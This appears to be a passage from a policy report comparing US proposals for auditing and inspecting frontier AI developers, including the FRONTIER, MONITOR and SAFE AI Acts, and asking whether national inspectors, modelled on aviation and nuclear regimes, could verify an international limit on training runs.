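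The September accord between Trump and technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, focuses on voluntary measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

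Under such an arrangement, an auditor can see only what its contract with the developer allows. It could visit a training site if the developer, the cloud provider and the building's operator all agreed. Consent removes the need for a statute or a warrant, so this is the quickest way to get an outsider into an American data hall. But the developer can end the contract, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason not to press for access. The government cannot impose penalties under the accord, although the Federal Trade Commission might treat a company's public promise of an audit as deceptive if the company broke it.

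Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in October that profit and competition make safety promises hard to keep, because a company that spends time on safety can fall behind one that does not. Some states are already replacing promises with legal requirements. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's overview of American frontier AI rules.

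### What the FRONTIER Act would open

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require audits under federal law. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own published safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed private verification organisation to judge whether that framework was adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months.

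Both kinds of examiner would have a right to the records, staff, systems and other information they reasonably needed. The developer could require an annual auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and could forbid copying. It could impose only narrow security rules on the verification organisation, which would have to disclose any material limit on its access. This form of managed access is workable, and it would let an examiner read the research records that the chemical statute generally keeps from inspectors.

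A developer that refused access to its verification organisation could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. A company that had just reached the top tier would be spending about $9 million a day on AI, so it could afford to pay the penalty for a while. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which is a stronger threat because a company that defies one is in contempt of court.

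These access clauses place a duty on the developer but do not give an official a right to enter a data centre. OpenAI could show an auditor its own job records from Abilene, but it could not order Oracle to open a rack. The disclosure statement that large developers would file covers their offices and owners but not their training sites or chips. An agency with only these statements would lack the list of sites that a routine inspection warrant depends on.

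The bill would, however, provide a way to stop the computers, which the Texas timetable lacks. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development as well as its release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as officials served it on the developer. It would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted together with the developer, which should include a cloud provider that kept a suspended run going.

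The Secretary could not use this power simply to enforce a treaty limit. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A training run could exceed a treaty limit without anyone being able to show such a risk. The bill's threshold is 100 times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, and the regulator could raise it but not lower it. At the speed that draft assumes, the whole Abilene campus would need about 27 hours to reach the bill's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In roughly the same time, it could finish more than 100 runs at the treaty's limit without producing any model that the bill covers.

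Broadband Breakfast reports that the July bill would have stopped states from adding duties on audits and incident reporting, whereas Trahan's November revision would let stronger state laws stand. The revision still relies on private verification organisations and, according to Hashim and colleagues, contains no binding federal safety standards.

### The rival bills

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the testing. A developer that refused to cooperate would presumably be denied a licence, which is a stronger incentive than a daily fine. But the licensing decision would come after training had ended, so it could not by itself enforce a ban on a training run.

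The SAFE AI Act comes closest to resident inspection. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. CAISI could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs used to develop them. If computing power counts as one of those inputs, and it plainly should, the government could directly order an American company to obey a treaty's limit on training.

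Two Democrats and a Republican in Congress have outlined an AI safety bill that they promise will include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Evaluators working inside a company would usually work in its offices, but a treaty inspector would also need to enter the data halls, which often belong to someone else. Congress would therefore have to extend the evaluators' access to cover building operators and cloud providers.

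The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require more disclosure. Developers would have to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A company that did not comply could not deploy its model and would face steep daily fines. Handing over weights would give the government excellent evidence about a finished model, but it would also create another copy that a spy could steal.

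Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Only the department could then act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this process could make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it is now. The June suspension supports that argument, since the department did not have to persuade a judge first. A developer could answer that a decision driven by rival advisers is a good reason to involve a judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

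Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November. He proposed mandatory risk assessments before training begins and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Evaluators with that access could see the job records that stalled the inspection in the Texas timetable.

In the table, "none reported" means that published accounts of a proposal describe no right to enter a data centre.

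| Proposal | Who gets access | To what | What compels the developer | Entry to a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September accord | Auditors the developer hires | Whatever the contract allows | Political pressure | By invitation |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Hired auditors, and licensed private organisations for the largest developers | Records, staff and systems | Up to $1 million a day; injunction | Not in the access clauses |
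| FRONTIER Act, revised outline | Private verification organisations | Evidence for evaluating developers and models | Government power to block dangerous models | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Models before release | No release without approval | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models before internal use or release | Civil penalties; power to block a model | Access inside the company; none reported for other companies' data centres |
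| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Code, training data and weights | No deployment without compliance; daily fines | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The developer and its models | A judge can halt a model that poses an imminent risk | None reported |

The AI Kill Switch Act is not in the table because it is mainly about control. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain incidents, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. But the Act covers systems that companies offer to others, so it might not apply to a developer that kept a model to itself.

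### Could a treaty rely on national inspectors?

If Congress passed a thoroughly amended version of one of these bills, American officials might know a great deal about American training sites. A treaty could then use their work instead of sending international inspectors into every building. Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) set out such a system in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own regulators) rather than individual companies or models.

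To earn a certificate, a country would need laws that meet the standards and a regulator able to enforce them. Certified countries would put pressure on uncertified ones by refusing goods that use their AI and by not sending them specialised chips. The international organisation would mostly examine a ministry, while national officials would enter private buildings with national warrants. This avoids much of the constitutional argument over foreigners exercising American power. The plan covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a military training run.

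Aviation already works this way. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries recognise each other's aircraft and pilot certificates if they meet international minimum standards. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has regularly audited the national regulators that issue those certificates. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation law, enough qualified inspectors and a record of fixing the problems they find.

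ICAO publishes serious concerns about a country's oversight, but it cannot ground an airline, so other countries decide how to respond. In 2015 it publicly flagged Thailand's oversight, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand replaced its regulator with a new authority and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. The United States runs a similar programme, and from May 2021 to September 2023 it barred Mexican airlines from adding American routes because Mexico's regulator fell short of ICAO standards. The airlines could keep their existing flights, so the penalty put pressure on the Mexican government without stopping air travel between the two countries.

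An auditor of a national AI regulator could ask many of the same questions, such as how many sites the regulator has visited, how often companies refused a visit, and whether its staff can read a training log. The auditor could also examine a sample of case files and accompany a few inspections. Good answers would justify some trust in the country's chip counts, even if no foreigner had checked each one.

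Two differences weaken the comparison with aviation. Aircraft fly abroad, so the countries they visit can inspect them, whereas a training run stays in its home country. Governments also gain little from unsafe airliners, but they may gain a great deal from letting a national developer get ahead. An audit can establish that a regulator is competent, but it is much less likely to reveal a government order to overlook one data centre.

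Even a competent regulator can lose other countries' confidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, two days before the FAA did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again. A foreign government might see the same weakness in AI bills that leave most of the examination to private organisations that developers hire.

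### When the inspector works for a rival

Rivals have reason not to trust each other's inspectors. If a Chinese official reported that a Chinese developer had stayed within the limit, American officials would ask whether the official would have been punished for reporting a violation. Beijing could ask much the same about CAISI, whose leader the White House removed in April after four days in the job.

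Countries could inspect in mixed teams. Brazil and Argentina, which had long suspected each other's nuclear programmes, created a joint inspectorate in 1991. Its Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian plants, and vice versa. The arrangement has lasted more than three decades, so neighbours and former rivals can evidently make it work. But relations had already improved when it began, neither country had nuclear weapons, and the IAEA also inspects both. The United States and China would start with much less trust.

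Mixed teams also bring back some of the legal problems that national inspection was meant to avoid. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), the Supreme Court held that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by taking journalists into a home while carrying out an arrest warrant, because the journalists were not there to help carry it out. A business has less privacy than a home, but a developer could use the ruling against an American inspector who brought a Chinese observer. Congress would need to state in the statute that the observer's presence is part of the inspection's purpose, and officials should name the observer in the warrant.

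Remote verification would reduce the need to trust anyone's inspector. Sealed meters and network taps could send the same readings to both governments. Until such devices are ready, China could, for example, pick racks at random from an American declaration, and American officials could read out the serial numbers on a live video link. This would catch careless errors, but it would not stop a government willing to fake the video, which is no longer difficult.

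Governments can also check each other through intelligence. The American–Soviet missile agreements of 1972 did not provide for on-site inspections. Each side used its own satellites and other "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites can find a large data centre, and its cooling equipment gives some idea of its power use. If China's declaration omitted such a site, American analysts might notice. They would be much less likely to notice a forbidden training run at a declared site, for the same reason that a power meter would not reveal it.

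AI inspection could follow the pattern of nuclear safeguards, in which the IAEA checks each country's own accounts against independent measurements. Countries that already share intelligence could probably accept each other's national inspections after an audit. Between the United States and China, national inspectors could prepare the declarations and do most of the routine counting, but each side would want its own inspectors, or international ones, to repeat a sample of the other's work.

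### Comparing the two routes

The president can impose an export control within days, whereas a statute or a treaty has to get through the Senate. From January, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 members of the House, according to Lau and colleagues. If every senator votes, a treaty needs 67 votes, including at least 11 from Republicans. A bill needs 60 votes to end debate, so it would need only four Republicans. That lower threshold helps only if the president signs the bill, and Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

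Inspections would also not begin as soon as a bill passed. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would take effect in mid-2028. But a treaty would also need a national statute, so work on the statute now would still be useful if negotiations later succeeded.

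A national statute can bind an American company directly, but it constrains the American government less than a treaty would. Congress could repeal it, or a president could stop enforcing it, without breaking a promise to another country. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting order on his first day back in office. A president can withdraw from many treaties too, but usually has to give notice, so other countries would know that the inspections were about to end.

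Developers would find national inspectors easier to accept than international ones. An American evaluator with a security clearance could study training code that no American company would show to a Chinese official. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information unless the law authorises them to. But the same secrecy would make the results less useful abroad. China would hear that an American developer had passed an American inspection but would see none of the evidence, so it would have little reason to restrain its own developers in return.

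Congress could narrow that gap before any treaty exists. It could add a clause to one of the pending bills allowing the regulator to share a short list of facts with any government that provides the same facts about its own sites. The list could include the number of chips at each declared site and the total computing used in each large training run. The clause could also let foreign auditors examine how the regulator established those facts.
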